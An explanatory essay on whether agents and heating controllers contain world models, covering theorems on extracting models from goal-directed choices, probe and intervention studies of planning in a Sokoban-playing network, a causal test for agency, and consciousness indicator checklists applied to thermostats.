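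The agent's first button press shows its goal, A for at most a set number of successes and B for more. If the true probability of success is 0.7, the chance of more than six successes in ten attempts is about 65 per cent, so a perfect agent presses B. When the tester raises the dividing line to seven, the chance of at most seven successes is about 62 per cent, so the agent presses A. The midpoint between six and seven, divided by ten, gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 attempts, the agent switches between 69 and 70, which gives 0.695.

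By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the tester can recover the whole model without looking inside the agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each probability p is at most:

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the button press adds one. For a perfect agent and p = 0.7, the error is at most about 0.14 at depth 21 and about 0.05 at depth 201. An agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success at depth 201 has the same limit on its error as a perfect agent at depth 21. An agent can therefore fail most of its long goals and still reveal a fairly accurate model.

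### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices put no limits on the probabilities, even if it always makes the best choice. To make the room warmer at the next step, a controller only has to pick whichever option is more likely to work. It will turn on the heating whether the chances of success are 90 per cent with heating and 10 per cent without, or 30 per cent with and 20 per cent without.

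An ordinary thermostat responds to the present temperature and accepts only one kind of instruction, a new set point. So the theorem gives no reason to attribute a model to it, although it doesn't rule one out. The planning thermostat, for example, has a model even though it can make the same choices as an ordinary one.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a model, but not that the agent uses a model to make them. If an engineer stored the right first move for every goal in an enormous table, the tester could extract the same probabilities from it, although the table never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how an agent uses its model, for example whether it plans.

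Their experiments do not fill this gap, because the agents already had explicit models and planned with them. The experiments tested the method for extracting models, not whether agents without a built-in model develop one. The agents were trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and the recovered models were fairly accurate even though every agent failed completely at some goals. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.048 for those trained on 5,000.

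In a 2024 forerunner of this theorem, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Adapting to such changes requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the earlier theorem also leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

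*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. It also shows that the agent has to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires. Choosing partly at random makes the extracted model less precise, but the agent still needs one.

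In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that no realistic agent is good at everything, so they test an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. A heating controller might pass for "heater on, frosty morning" and fail for "heater on, window open". Where it fails, the tester can't infer from its choices what would really happen. This test suits real controllers better, but it compares the agent's choices with the true probability, which the tester must already know.

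Like Wentworth's theorem, all these results depend on a variety of tasks. The learned policy in the Brussels house had a little variety, because Liebeskind and colleagues randomly changed the comfort limits between training runs and gave them to the policy as inputs. But its general job stayed the same, and nobody could give it a goal such as making the room comfortable exactly six times out of ten.

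### Planning inside a model-free agent

Researchers can also look inside a trained agent. The best-studied case is a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design in 2019. Nobody gave the network a model of the game, but it played as though it planned, and it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving.

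Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found the network's plans using probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal values. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto that square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it, and in which direction. Both did far better than similar classifiers given only the board, so the network's internal values already encoded much of what it was going to do.

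Bush and colleagues displayed the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, and the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when one was blocked. The predicted routes became more accurate if the player had to stand still for five steps first.

A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the plans. They designed puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added the internal pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. In the most responsive layer, this made the player take the long route in 98.8 per cent of trials, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns. Similar changes to a box's route worked in 80.6 per cent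 of trials, compared with 4.1 per cent for random patterns. The plans therefore helped to control what the network did.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied a similar network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found that the network's internal plan predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes paced back and forth at the start of a puzzle, which gave it more time to compute.

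A plan differs from a model, since someone can follow a planned route without representing why it works. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights, the fixed numbers it had learned. Some of these weights encode how a push in each direction changes a box's position, and the network uses them to extend a route square by square. Walls produce negative values that stop the route and can erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned model of the game.

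They also repeatedly erased what 59 plan-carrying channels had stored from earlier moves, and the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by only 10.5 per cent. Making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong enabled a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle.

In the newest follow-up, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether the network planned. The agents had neither the 2025 results nor internet access. On average, they rediscovered 75.8 per cent of the findings that Du and Chung had listed from the 2025 study. They were better at finding the plans than at explaining or changing them, and they missed the fact that the network searches from both ends. This result gives some support to the original findings,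 although the agents may have seen the published paper in their training data.

### "Model-free" describes the training

The Sokoban network is model-free only in the sense that its designers gave it neither a model nor a separate procedure for learning one. Training rewarded it for solving puzzles, and a partial model turned out to help.

Other reinforcement learning controllers have explicit models from the start. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested one such controller and a model predictive controller for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Compared with a constant set point, the reinforcement learning controller saved 20.9 per cent of the heating energy and the predictive controller 18.1 per cent, a difference well within the uncertainty. Both controllers learned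 equations for the house from data and used them to plan, and Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary between the two methods "blurry".

A finished controller can also lack the model that was used to train it. An engineer could train a small network to copy a predictive controller's choices and install only the network, which might work like a table of stored choices. So knowing whether a controller was made by hand, by planning or by trial and error is not enough to know whether the finished device has a model.

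The Sokoban network plans, but this does not show that the learned policy in the Brussels house does too. The Sokoban network has a memory and repeats its calculations several times before each move, which lets it extend a route step by step. The heating policy has no memory and passes its inputs through only two hidden layers. It may still represent something like the temperature three hours from now. Researchers could train a probe to look for that, then alter the represented value and see whether the policy starts heating earlier or later.

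### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A controller with a model isn't necessarily an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this causal test, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

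Kenton and colleagues applied the test to a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. The thermostat together with the process that designed it therefore passes the test.

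The same distinction applies to a learned policy. If the heater cooled the room during training, trial and error would produce a policy that turned it off in a cold room. Training is therefore part of an agent in this sense. Once the engineers fix the policy's weights, the policy will usually keep making the same choices even if the heater starts cooling the room. Some trained systems can adapt from recent experience without changing their weights, and these could pass the test on their own.

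This test gives different answers from the search for a model. The predictive controller in the Brussels house uses an explicit model to plan a day ahead. But if someone reversed the effect of the heat pump and nobody refitted the model, the controller would keep planning as if heating warmed the house, so by itself it fails the test. Ashby's homeostat has no predictive model, but after someone reverses a connection, it keeps changing its wiring until it is stable again, so it seems to pass. The test detects whether a system adapts, which is possible by blind search.

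Richens and Everitt, who both helped write the 2022 paper, proved a theorem in 2024 that connects adaptation with models. The homeostat is not a counterexample, because the theorem concerns agents that respond well to a large range of changes as soon as they are told about them. The homeostat has to undergo each change first and may take many trials to recover. A system that changes its policy correctly before anything goes wrong needs to be able to predict what its actions will do.

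The answer also depends on where people draw the boundary of the system. If an engineer refits the model every spring, the predictive controller is part of a larger system that adapts, and software could do the refitting automatically. Kenton and colleagues accept this dependence. We therefore can't say whether the controller is an agent until we specify whether it includes its training or maintenance, or is only the device on the wall.

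### What consciousness checklists make of a heating controller

Having a model or adapting does not show that a controller has experiences. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 indicators of consciousness drawn from scientific theories. They include a global workspace, a mechanism for monitoring which perceptions are reliable, and a model of the system's own attention. Two others are agency, which involves learning from feedback to pursue goals, and embodiment, which involves modelling how the system's outputs affect its inputs.

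An ordinary thermostat has none of these indicators, unless someone reads them very loosely. The learned heating policy stopped learning from feedback when training ended, so its agency is doubtful for the same reason as in the causal test. The predictive controller plausibly has embodiment, since it models how the heat pump will change its temperature readings and uses that model to control the house. None of the three has a global workspace or a model of its own attention.

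The predictive controller's Kalman filter is a harder case because the way it tracks uncertainty resembles monitoring the reliability of perception. The theory behind that indicator was about brains, where such monitoring affects what a person believes and does in general, but in the heating controller it only adjusts a few estimated temperatures. It is unclear from the list's wording how much a system must be able to do with an indicator before it counts.

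*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) is a shorter account of the method by Butlin, Long and colleagues, with Chalmers among the new authors. It treats the indicators as evidence that makes consciousness more or less likely, not as a test a system can pass. On that approach, the predictive controller may be a slightly better candidate for consciousness than a thermostat, but both are very weak candidates.

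The method leaves the largest disagreements open. The 2023 report took as a working assumption that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, which Seth doubts. It also set aside integrated information theory, which holds that the physical wiring matters, not just the computation. Someone who agrees with Chalmers that all information might come with experience could accept every result on the list and still think that the thermostat has a little experience.
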